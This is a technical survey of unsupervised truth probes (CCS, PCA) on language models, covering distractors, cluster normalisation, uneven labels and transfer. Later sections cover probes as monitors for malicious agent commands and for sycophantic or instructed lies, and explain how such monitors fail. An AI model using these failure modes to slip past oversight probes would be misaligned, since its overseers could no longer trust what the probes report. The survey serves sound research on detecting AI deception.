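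Laurito and colleagues also used CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and their results on it varied too much to interpret. On Mistral-7B, the PCA probe scored 66% with the default prompt and 79% with both the literal and professor prompts. CCS scored 66% with the default prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor one. The supervised probe scored 81% with all three. So a linear probe could detect truth equally well with each prompt, and the instructions mainly affected whether the unsupervised methods found it. Mistral's direct answers were 72% correct with the default prompt, 71% with the literal one and 65% with the professor one, so the instructions did not make them more accurate.

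These experiments show that CCS and PCA can find a feature other than truth even when truth is linearly readable. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary data, because the researchers chose the strength of the distractors. "Banana" and "Shed", like Alice's two stated opinions, split the data into random halves, and an even split gives a yes-or-no feature its largest variance. A natural distractor may be weaker or affect only a few questions. It may also be correlated with truth, in which case a probe that follows it would keep some of its accuracy. The pleasantness of the answers in COPA shows that natural distractors exist, and Canavan and colleagues later tested more realistic ones.

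### How a shared word can affect a contrast pair

When the results appeared, the researcher Samuel Marks doubted that some of them were possible. Both texts in a pair end in the same planted word, so a probe that detects only that word gives both the same probability. If the probe is confident, its consistency loss is close to 1 for every pair. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a total loss of only 0.25, so training should not produce a word detector. Such a detector also could not separate the pairs into two groups, because its averaged prediction is 0.5 for all of them. The PCA probe uses differences within pairs, where the effect of a shared word cancels out.

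The answer is that the probe can detect a combination of the planted feature and the label, as in the earlier example of questions that mention animals. With Alice's opinion, there are four combinations:

| Alice's opinion | Label at the end | Do they match? | Probability from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Yes | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | No | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | No | 0 |
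| Negative | Negative | Yes | 1 |

The first two rows form one contrast pair, and the last two form another. In both pairs, the probabilities are confident and opposite, so the CCS loss is 0. The probe classifies the first pair as "positive" and the second as "negative", matching Alice's opinion each time. With the random words, the probe would give a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed".

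Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this allows a much simpler reading of the second experiment. The probe may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" are the same word, in which case it would not show how the model represents Alice's beliefs. The two readings predict the same answer for every prompt in the experiment. Prompts that express Alice's view in other words, such as "Alice hated it", could help distinguish them.

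The third experiment contains no such repetition, because Alice has not yet answered the final question. But a probe could still give Alice's answer to every company question by following a simple rule about words, which is to reject the option "Company" wherever it appears. To match the results, it would also have to recognise the other topics.

A correct label for a film review also involves a match, because the label has to fit the review's tone. Comparing two words is probably easier for a model than comparing a label with a review's tone, which may be why the match between words is so prominent.

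### Whether models represent such combinations

A linear probe cannot detect whether the opinion matches the label if the model only represents the two along separate directions. If each contributes +1 or −1 times some weight to the probe's score, the scores of the two matching texts in the table sum to zero, and so do those of the two mismatching texts. No threshold can then put both matching texts on one side and both mismatching texts on the other. A linear probe can detect the match only if the model also represents it along a further direction.

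Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, argued that models linearly represent the XOR of arbitrary features. If two features and their XOR each have a direction, a linear readout can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features, which could be useful in later layers. Marks found Shah's claim so implausible that he set out to disprove it, and he reported the outcome in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

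Marks took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained supervised probes on hidden states from LLaMA-2-13B. The probes could detect the combination of the name and the word "not" almost perfectly, though a model has no obvious use for it. He also subtracted the average hidden state of the negated statements from the hidden state of each one, and did the same for the affirmative statements, much as CCS does with its "Yes" and "No" texts. A linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the combination. He concluded that Shah was right.

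The appropriate baseline for these probes is 75%, because a probe that detects whether at least one of the two features is present gets three of the four combinations right. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but they did no better than 75% on the combination. The combination therefore seems to depend on something the model learned in training.

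Others had less clear results. One commenter used a different model and combined the two names with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes detected each feature with more than 90% accuracy but the combination with at most 75%, no better than the baseline. Another commenter reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat the baseline only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. Models evidently represent some of these combinations, but not every model represents every one.

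In Marks's data, the combination was also much less salient than the features themselves. The word "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while the combination became visible only from the sixth onwards. It may seem odd that so faint a feature could determine what CCS and PCA find. The explanation lies in what contrast pairs and normalisation remove. Laurito and colleagues derive this in general, and a simplified version needs only three terms. Let *u* be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let *s* be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The difference between the "positive" and the "negative" text of a pair is then

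**L** + *u***K** + *s***T**,

where **L** is the effect of the label, **K** the effect of combining the label with the word, and **T** the effect of truth. The word's own effect is the same in both texts and cancels out. If *u* and *s* are balanced, the average difference is **L**, so normalisation leaves *u***K** + *s***T**. The two largest effects, those of the label and the word, are now gone. If **K** is longer than **T** and at right angles to it, the first principal component is **K**, and the PCA probe sorts the pairs by word.

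Such combinations could also harm supervised probes when the data change. Suppose a probe learns to detect truth from statements that all begin with "Alice:", where truth and the combination of truth with the name always agree. If these two features contribute ±3 and ±1 to the activations, the difference-in-means direction is (3, 1), and the scores are ±(9 + 1) = ±10. On statements that begin with "Bob:", the combination is reversed, and the scores are ±(9 − 1) = ±8. The probe still works, but if the two features were equally salient, every score on Bob's statements would be 0. In Marks's experiment, probes trained on Alice's statements did transfer to Bob's, which suggests that truth was more salient than the combination.

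Marks thought that researchers might be able to manage distractors such as "true according to Alice", but not arbitrary combinations of features, whose number grows exponentially. He would be more optimistic about CCS if those combinations turned out not to matter in practice. Shah's side replied that contrast pairs and linear probes are useful tools, but saw no good reason to expect them to work better without labels.

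### Cluster normalisation

The formula above also suggests a remedy. In the "Banana" pairs *u* is always 1, so the average difference among them is **L** + **K**. Subtracting this average removes the combination along with the label. Laurito and colleagues call the method cluster normalisation, and it finds the groups without being told about the planted word:

1. Average the two hidden states of each contrast pair. Effects that reverse with the label cancel, while effects that both texts share remain.
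2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of groups in advance.
3. Within each group, subtract the average "positive" state from every "positive" state and the average "negative" state from every "negative" state. Then rescale the states to equal variance.
4. Train CCS or the PCA probe on all the groups together.

An example without the rescaling shows the effect on the differences within pairs. Its three coordinates stand for the label, the combination of label and word, and truth.

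| Pair | Raw difference | Normalised together | Normalised within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, positive review | (10, 6, 4) | (0, 6, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Banana, negative review | (10, 6, −4) | (0, 6, −4) | (0, 0, −4) |
| Shed, positive review | (10, −6, 4) | (0, −6, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Shed, negative review | (10, −6, −4) | (0, −6, −4) | (0, 0, −4) |

After ordinary normalisation, the combination has a variance of 36 and truth has a variance of 16, so PCA finds the combination. Normalising within groups removes the combination and leaves only truth.

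Laurito and colleagues use the groups only for training. They normalise the test data in the ordinary way, because a question from a new dataset may not belong to any of the training groups. The distractor is therefore still present in the test data, and the probe's output must not depend on it.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
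|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| PCA probe | 51 | 68 |
| PCA probe with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised logistic regression | 94 | 85 |

With random words, cluster normalisation raises the accuracy of CCS and PCA from near chance to about 80%, still well below the supervised probe. With Alice's opinion, it helps CCS but makes almost no difference to PCA. Across all six models, it usually improves results with random words, but less so with Alice's opinion. On Phi-2, it makes the results with Alice's opinion worse.

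The method works only if the average of a pair's hidden states does not reveal the correct answer. Film reviews could violate this condition because both texts in a pair contain the same review, whose tone may affect both hidden states. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by tone, "positive" would be the correct label for every pair in one group and for none in the other. Normalising within the groups would then remove truth along with the distractor. Laurito and colleagues say the condition seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

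Cluster normalisation also cannot separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's beliefs. It removes Alice's stated opinion because that opinion is the same for every pair in a group, but a character's beliefs can vary from question to question. Suppose the algorithm put all the company questions from the third experiment into one group. The correct answer and Alice's answer would each be choice 1 for some questions and choice 2 for others. Both features would vary within the group and reverse between the two texts of each pair, so normalisation would remove neither.

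The results on CommonClaim fit this limit. Cluster normalisation changed each average accuracy by at most one point, and the default prompt still gave the worst results. Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods that impose more logical conditions than CCS could exclude distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of a consistent character.

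## Tests with lifelike distractors, uneven labels and unanswerable questions

The datasets that Burns and colleagues used suited CCS well. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, every question had a right answer, and other features were seldom more prominent than truth. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that CCS often comes very close to matching a supervised probe under such conditions. Questions whose answers nobody can check may not meet these conditions. Canavan and colleagues, most of whom also worked on that paper, therefore built datasets with stronger distractors, uneven labels or questions that have no settled answer.

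The set-up imitates a situation in which people can check easy answers but not hard ones. A method may use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easy task, or both. It gets no information about distractors or about how often "Yes" is correct. The easy task is to judge statements that one number is larger than another. The models are the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, trained only to predict text.

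| Method | Labels used for training | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Asks the model directly |
| Bootstrapped prompting | None | Uses the model's answers from one round as worked examples in the next |
| CCS and PCA probe | None | Search the hard task's contrast pairs for a direction |
| Easy-data probe (supervised) | Easy task | Learns from number comparisons, then scores the hard task |
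| CCS with easy labels | Easy task | Minimises a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and a supervised loss on the easy one |
| Ensembles | None or easy task | Add up the scores of many random probes or principal components |

Canavan and colleagues set up the probes using information that would not be available in real use. They used labels to choose the signs, and they read the activations at the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems.

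### A professor's answer

The first test uses maths problems from GSM8K. Each prompt gives a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, followed by the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. The model has to complete "I think this claim is" with "True" or "False".

Canavan and colleagues applied one of three distractors to a randomly chosen solution in each problem, so the distractors are not correlated with correctness. The first adds the remark "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" to the prompt, followed by that solution's answer. The other two change only the solution's style, one with extra punctuation and the other with verbs in the past or future tense.

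The professor's remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and the changed tense by at most 2. The remark resembles Alice's stated opinion in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The cluster normalisation of Laurito and colleagues did not noticeably improve the accuracy of CCS or the PCA probe when the remark was present.

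Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That fits the order of the results, but measuring how much each feature makes the activations vary would be a more direct test. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from reasonable trust in an expert. A professor's answer is normally good evidence for a model that cannot solve the problem itself, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor is right only half the time. Punctuation gives no evidence about the answer, and it reduced accuracy less.

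### Political statements and online comments

Two further tests use distractors that were already in the data. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so sorting the statements by politics gives no information about their accuracy. The prompt indicates the target label by claiming either that the statement is politically left-wing or that it is factually correct.

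When the prompt asked about politics, the answers from all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked about accuracy, the answers still matched political leaning better, except for those from ensembles of principal components. This failure affected prompting and the supervised probe trained on number comparisons, as well as CCS and PCA.

Many PolitiFact statements are also hard to judge from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a politician quoted the right budget figure, but it can probably tell which side the politician is on. If so, its activations would represent the statement's accuracy only weakly because the model lacks the relevant facts, and a better search method could recover only part of that information.

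Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation on Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites, because each comment contains the evidence needed to judge it. Each prompt included a claim that the comment was toxic or a claim that it was sexually explicit. With every method except bootstrapped prompting, answers to the prompts about sexual explicitness matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

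In both datasets, the two members of a contrast pair contain the same distractor, so a probe can track it only through its combination with the final word, as with Alice's opinion. These results suggest that such combinations can be salient for ordinary features as well as planted ones.

### What uneven labels do to the truth signal

Uneven labels weaken the truth signal because normalisation subtracts part of it. Suppose truth contributes +*d* to the difference within a pair if the correct answer is "Yes" and −*d* if it is "No". If "Yes" is correct for a share *p* of the questions, the average contribution is

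*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*.

Normalisation subtracts this average, which leaves 2(1 − *p*)*d* for the "Yes" questions and −2*pd* for the "No" questions. The variance across all the questions is 4*p*(1 − *p*)*d*², the formula given earlier for normalisation.

The table gives the results for *d* = 1. The last column is for a probe that has found exactly the right direction, when other features add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score.

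| Share of "Yes" answers | Score when "Yes" is correct | Score when "No" is correct | Variance due to truth | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 | 52% |

The accuracy falls because normalisation moves the common answer's scores close to 0, where a little noise can push them to the wrong side. With 99% "Yes" answers, always answering "Yes" would be 99% accurate, but the probe is barely better than chance. It still ranks the questions very well. The two groups remain 2 apart, and the AUROC is 0.998 in all three rows. A better threshold would fix this, but finding one requires some labels or an estimate of how often "Yes" is correct.

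This can also happen to a probe trained on balanced data. Burns and colleagues recompute the averages on each new dataset. If 99% of the new questions have the same answer, recomputing the averages is enough to move the threshold into the middle of the larger group. Keeping the old averages avoids this, but it removes the protection against shifts that move all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states together.

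Uneven labels also make the probe more likely to find the wrong direction, and a new threshold can't fix that. For example, suppose an uncorrelated distractor has half the variance that truth has in balanced data. The distractor becomes the first principal component once more than about 85% of the questions have the same answer. CCS can have the same problem because of its confidence loss.

For questions with two options, experimenters can balance the labels without knowing the answers by putting the options in random order. Yes-no questions are harder to balance. One could ask "Is this command safe?" about a random half of a set of commands and "Is this command malicious?" about the rest, and normalise the two groups together. But if all the commands are safe, the correct answer depends only on which question was used. A probe could then learn to match the wording of the question with the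 answer, without representing safety.

### Tests with uneven labels

Angsten and Hays noticed the problem while trying to replicate the original CCS results. Their paper, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), illustrates it with a case in which "Yes" is correct for one question in three. Normalisation reverses one of the pairs, so even a probe with the right direction is only 66.7% accurate. This happens when the model represents truth more weakly for some questions than for others. For example, truth might contribute 1, −1 and −6 to the differences within three pairs. Subtracting the average of −2 gives 3, 1 and −4, so the second pair now has the wrong sign.

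To test how much this matters in practice, Angsten and Hays took some of the original models and datasets and removed some of the examples with one of the two answers. On the IMDB film reviews, the accuracy and AUROC of CCS fell considerably once the split reached 80 to 20. On RTE, they fell somewhat less, and only once the split reached 90 to 10. CCS was surprisingly robust on some other datasets. The lower AUROC suggests that the direction itself got worse, because a misplaced threshold would not change how the probe ranks the questions.

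Canavan and colleagues repeated the test on GSM8K with the 8-billion-parameter model, showing one solution per prompt. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected from the argument about normalisation. But when all of them were incorrect, both did at least as well as with a balanced set.

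The formula above gives zero variance in both cases, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. However, it assumes that truth contributes equally to every pair. If the model instead represents an absurd solution as clearly wrong and a subtly flawed one as nearly right, incorrect solutions will differ from one another along the truth direction. Subtracting their average preserves these differences, so a probe could find the direction from incorrect solutions alone. If correct solutions differ less along this direction, a probe trained only on them would have much less variance to learn from. This would explain both results, but it is only a conjecture.

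Uneven labels are much less of a problem for supervised probes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of supervised probe to recognise spam emails from 1 to 10 spam examples. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails gave better results on average than using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, and raised AUROC by 0.045 for the five best probes. On a test of dishonest answers, adding 340 honest examples raised AUROC by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains almost vanished. On spam text messages, a different kind of data, the extra emails changed AUROC by only about 0.01 in either direction.

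The linear probes in these experiments gave the rare class more weight in the loss, which requires labels that an unsupervised method doesn't have. Canavan and colleagues suggest using rough labels from zero-shot prompting to rebalance the training set. But if the model's answers follow political leaning instead of accuracy, for example, these labels would balance the training set by political leaning and could leave the split between true and false examples as uneven as before.

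### Safe and malicious commands

Catching rare failures is a natural use for a truth probe, but most of the available examples will be harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested this case on sequences of ten computer commands from earlier experiments with an AI agent. In the safe sequences the agent works on an assigned task, and in the malicious ones it also downloads and runs a stand-in for malware. The prompt contains a description of the task, the commands and a question about whether they look suspicious. The dataset has 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appears in both the training and the test set.

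In the training set, 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. With 99% or 100%, only the supervised probe trained on easy labels from number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe never trains on the command sequences, so their balance cannot affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS trained on a balanced set of commands reached about 0.75.

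Uneven labels only partly explain the weak results, because the unsupervised methods already did poorly with a balanced set. In their summary, Canavan and colleagues attribute the poor performance to distractors such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths overall, so length is a poor guide to which is which. But length can still vary a great deal from one sequence to the next, and PCA picks out the directions of greatest variation.

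A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A probe could therefore classify some sequences correctly by recognising the weaker model's style rather than malice, so even the better scores may overstate how well the probes detect malicious commands.

### Claims without a settled answer

CCS assumes that exactly one text in each pair is true. Burns and colleagues limited their method to questions with a well-defined answer and left less clear-cut ones to future work. For a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, a probability near 0.5 for both texts may be sensible, but the confidence loss penalises that output. Burns and colleagues note that this loss can be read as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false.

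Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims of this kind and applied the methods to the 70-billion-parameter model. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in between. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variance of all the scores comes from differences among the maths solutions. If *G* stands for the maths scores and *P* for the political ones, with averages *μ*_G and *μ*_P, the relative confidence on maths is

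½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²].

Suppose half of the maths solutions score 2 and the other half −2, so that Var(*G*) = 4. The measure then behaves as follows:

| Scores of the political claims | Relative confidence on maths |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 2 and half −2 | 50% |
| All 6 | 18% |

In the second row, the method is equally confident about both subjects. In the third, it has mainly separated politics from maths.

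Every method without labels for the mixed task scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. The methods made different mistakes. CCS tended to separate the two subjects. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but treated political claims like facts, and classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did much better, but Canavan and colleagues had trained it with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, which requires knowing which claims have no settled answer.

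A CCS probe that separates maths problems from political claims makes the same kind of mistake as the imagined probe that sorted questions by whether they mentioned an animal. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that these two subjects are unusually easy to tell apart, so a more natural mixture might not cause this mistake. But the confidence loss would still penalise an answer of 0.5, even when that answer is justified.

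### Ensembles and easy labels

Even if the strongest feature is a distractor, truth may be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components and weighted them in one of two ways.

Consensus weighting needs no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the training examples. This prevents probes with opposite signs from cancelling each other out. But aligning the signs also adds together the small influences that a salient distractor has on many random probes.

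The other way weights each probe according to its AUROC on the easy task, the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. Ensembles of principal components were the only method that avoided political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes to give their scores equal variance made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor's remark, so high-variance directions seem to have contributed useful information there.

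Similarly, CCS can be trained with labels on easy examples. The labels should exclude directions unrelated to truth, while the CCS loss adapts the probe to the hard task. This combination sometimes did better than other methods, but not reliably. One likely reason is that easy labels can exclude only distractors that occur in the easy data. Statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than forty-two" have no political leaning. If the direction for political leaning does not vary among them, a probe that combines truth and politics classifies them as well as a probe for truth alone. The supervised loss is then the same for both probes, and the CCS loss may be lower for the one that includes politics. Easy examples that vary in political leaning would help, but choosing them requires knowing about the distractor in advance.

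### Noticing a failure without labels

The researchers could detect all these failures only because they had labels for the test data. On questions that people cannot check, a CCS probe that has found political leaning can be as confident and consistent as one that has found truth, so a low loss does not show which of the two a probe has found. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. People might not discover that a method was inadequate for this until it failed catastrophically, and good results on a benchmark such as GSM8K would have falsely reassured them.

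Some checks don't require labels. On LIAR, an experimenter could compare a probe's answers to the prompt about accuracy with its answers to the prompt about politics. If both sets of answers divide the statements into nearly the same two groups, the probe's answers probably don't depend on the question. But this check works only for distractors the experimenter has thought of, and a correct probe would also produce similar groups if accuracy and politics were correlated in the data.

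## Transfer between topics and tasks

Experimenters can fit CCS or the PCA probe to the questions they want answered, but those questions may contain strong distractors. They can instead fit the probe on easier, cleaner data and apply the resulting direction to those questions. This works only if the direction still tracks truth when the topic and the task change.

### How to read a transfer matrix

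To test this, researchers train a probe on each of several datasets and test every probe on every dataset. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Here is an invented example with accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Reviews | News topics | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 94 | 80 | 66 |
| News topics | 88 | 84 | 60 |
| Entailment | 70 | 38 | 58 |

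The diagonal (94, 84, 58) shows accuracy without transfer. All the probes do badly on entailment, so the news probe's 60% there is due more to the task than to the probe. Comparing each cell with the diagonal cell in its column is therefore a better way to judge transfer than looking at raw accuracy.

The probe trained on reviews is more accurate on entailment than the probe trained on entailment. This would be unusual for supervised probes, because training on labels from the test task normally gives the best direction. An unsupervised probe can easily do better after transfer, since the entailment data may contain a distractor that the reviews lack.

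The 38% accuracy results from the probe's direction flipping sign. If the experimenter uses the test labels to choose the better sign, that accuracy rises to 62%, and the entailment probe's average accuracy on the other two datasets rises from 54% to 66%.

### The original transfer tests

Burns and colleagues made transfer matrices for their ten datasets and six models, using CCS, the PCA probe, bimodal search and supervised logistic regression. On most datasets, CCS probes trained on other datasets were about as accurate as probes trained on the dataset itself, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". Training on film reviews worked about as well as training on the topics of encyclopaedia entries.

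The probes trained on Amazon reviews had an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.2% without transfer. The standard error of such averages is up to 0.8 points, so this difference doesn't show that transfer helps, but it does show that changing the task did not lower these probes' accuracy much on average. Burns and colleagues suggest that easy tasks make good training data because correct and incorrect answers differ more in the activations. They conclude that models may have a task-independent representation of truth, and that CCS may approximately find it.

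Burns and colleagues made transfer easier by recomputing the normalisation averages on each test dataset and choosing the better sign there. Random probes also benefit from both choices, and they averaged 64% in experiments by Fry and colleagues. Much of the 71.8% may therefore require no training.

When accuracy without transfer is near chance, as it was for CCS on RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder, a probe trained on another dataset could match it with random predictions.

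### Eight kinds of probe on eighteen datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares far more combinations on a single model, Llama-2-13b-chat. mishajw trained eight kinds of probe on 18 datasets at 10 of the model's 40 layers, for a total of 1,440 probes. Testing every probe on every dataset gave about 26,000 results. Each probe had 400 training questions and up to 2,000 test questions.

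| Probe | Uses labels to find the direction | Groups answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | No | Yes |
| PCA on single activations | No | No |
| Grouped PCA | No | Yes |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) | No | No |
| Difference in means | Yes | No |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Yes | No |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No |
| Grouped logistic regression | Yes | Yes |

The datasets come from three earlier projects, and each group has its own format:

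- Eight from Burns and colleagues, including reviews, news topics and yes-no questions. The prompt typically lists two choices and ends with one of them.
- Five from Zou and colleagues, with questions on science, common sense and reading comprehension. After the proposed answer comes the phrase "The probability of the answer being plausible is".
- Five from Marks and Tegmark, with plain statements about cities, translations and numbers.

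Probes did poorly up to layer 9. From layer 13 on, 36% of them reached more than 80% of the accuracy possible with training on the test dataset. The best was a supervised difference-in-means probe from layer 21, trained on encyclopaedia topics, which reached 92.8% of that accuracy on average. Changing its layer, training data or algorithm made little difference.

mishajw reads this as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model. The results fell short of 100%, however, which could mean that other features interfere with the probes or that the model represents truth in several distinct but highly correlated ways.

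### What "recovered accuracy" measures

To calculate recovered accuracy, mishajw first set a benchmark for each test dataset. Of all the probes trained on that dataset, the one with the highest accuracy on validation questions supplied the benchmark, which was its accuracy on the test questions. Then

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / benchmark,

with a maximum of 100%. If the benchmark is 90% and a transferred probe reaches 72%, it has recovered 80%.

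This measure adjusts for the difficulty of a dataset but gives credit for guessing. On questions with two possible answers, guessing gets about 50% accuracy, which is about half of a 99% benchmark but 80% of a 62.5% benchmark. A commenter asked whether the measure favours ineffective probes. mishajw replied that the benchmarks had looked sensible, but the post gives only one of them, 99.3% for a dataset of compound statements. The share of probes above 80% would be easier to interpret alongside the results of random probes.

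The four unsupervised methods also relied on labels. Labels determined the sign of each direction, and for some datasets mishajw used them to keep one true and one false answer per question. If a question has four answers and only one is correct, two answers picked at random would both be false half the time, and such a pair contains no contrast between true and false. Without labels, one would have to pair "this answer is correct" with "this answer is incorrect".

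For most datasets, a probe only had to score the true answer to a question above the false one. This required no threshold, so the probe's errors reflect the direction it found.

### Which methods and datasets transferred

Most methods performed similarly on average, with the supervised ones somewhat ahead. Grouped PCA clearly beat PCA on single activations, probably because single activations vary mainly with the content of the questions. If an activation is the sum of a part for the question and a part for the truth of the answer, ordinary PCA finds the largest variation in either part. Grouped PCA removes the question part by subtracting the average activation for each question.

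This differs slightly from the usual normalisation because the average difference between the two answer words remains. In the earlier example with cats, Paris and 22 + 59, grouped PCA would return a direction about 20° away from the truth direction, but it would still sort all three questions correctly.

LDA, a supervised method, transferred worst, although it beat difference in means on the training distribution. Its direction is

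*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*_true − *μ*_false),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives extra weight to axes with little noise. Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 along one axis, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.2 along another, where the noise is only 0.1. Difference in means has weights of (2, 0.2) and is 84% accurate. LDA has weights of (2, 20) and is 92% accurate. If the noise on the second axis rises to 1 in a new dataset, difference in means stays at 84% and LDA drops to 58%. The gain on the training data came from an axis that happened to be quiet there.

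The datasets from Burns and colleagues were generally the best to train on and the easiest to transfer to. One exception, a dataset of compound statements about cities, was better to train on than any other, and mishajw could not explain why.

mishajw grouped the datasets by how well probes transferred between them, and the groups matched the three projects the datasets came from. The Burns group includes film reviews and questions about everyday physics, which have little in common besides their format. The post suggests that some probes may adapt to the token that determines whether the text is true. This is usually the last token in two of the groups, but in the datasets from Zou and colleagues an added phrase follows it.

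In a comment on the post, one of the creators of the statement datasets reported seeing gaps within that group too. In LLaMA-2-13B, probes transferred better between city locations and translations, which both depend on recalling facts, than between either of these and number comparisons. Transfer also seemed to improve with model size, from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

### A test with harder shifts

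Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tested CCS on a different kind of task, in which LLaMA-30B had to decide which of two responses follows an instruction better. The benchmark has 15 pairs of training and test data, chosen because ordinary fine-tuning transferred badly from the training data to the test data. In one pair, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test.

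Methods could look at only one test example at a time, so they could not recompute averages on the new dataset. The main measure is

(accuracy after transfer − zero-shot accuracy) / accuracy the model can reach with test-task labels,

where the zero-shot method picks the response that the model finds less surprising. Matching the best accuracy on every pair would give an average of about 48%.

| Method | Accuracy without a shift | Gain over zero-shot after transfer |
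|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (supervised) | 86% | 12% |
| LAT, first prompt | 84% | 9% |
| LAT, second prompt | 80% | 4% |
| Fine-tuning (supervised) | 94% | 4% |
| CCS | 53% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | −1% |

CCS's accuracy without a shift was barely above guessing, so it had learned almost nothing to transfer, though Clymer and colleagues call its result competitive. On a larger set of shifts designed to expose specific mistakes, CCS had the highest average gain over the zero-shot method, at 16%. Guessing gained 8% there, because the zero-shot method often prefers the wrong response. A probe that learns little from the training data also avoids learning its misleading patterns.

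Even difference in means, the best method on the benchmark, was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Whether a common truth direction exists at all is easier to study with labels. Ying and colleagues trained supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of true and false claims:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
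- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

Another language model wrote most of the claims. To make the false versions, it sometimes added "not" and other times changed a number or name, so a probe could not rely on a single pattern. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of claim and transferred well to the other four. Ying and colleagues had chosen the layer and probe type for good transfer among these five kinds, which may have slightly inflated the result.

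Transfer failed on two datasets about lying. For the dataset of sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

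In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user expects a false statement, Ying and colleagues count a true one as a lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on both datasets. A probe trained on the inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims, which is low partly because of the inverted labels. A probe that followed literal truth would learn from those labels to score false statements higher, so its AUROC on ordinary claims would be near 0. A probe that followed the user's expectations would rank ordinary claims correctly, with an AUROC near 1. The observed value is between the two, but closer to 0.

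Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to contribute to the failure on sycophantic lies. More strongly regularised probes trained on ordinary claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the corresponding chat models.

### Why poor transfer does not rule out a common direction

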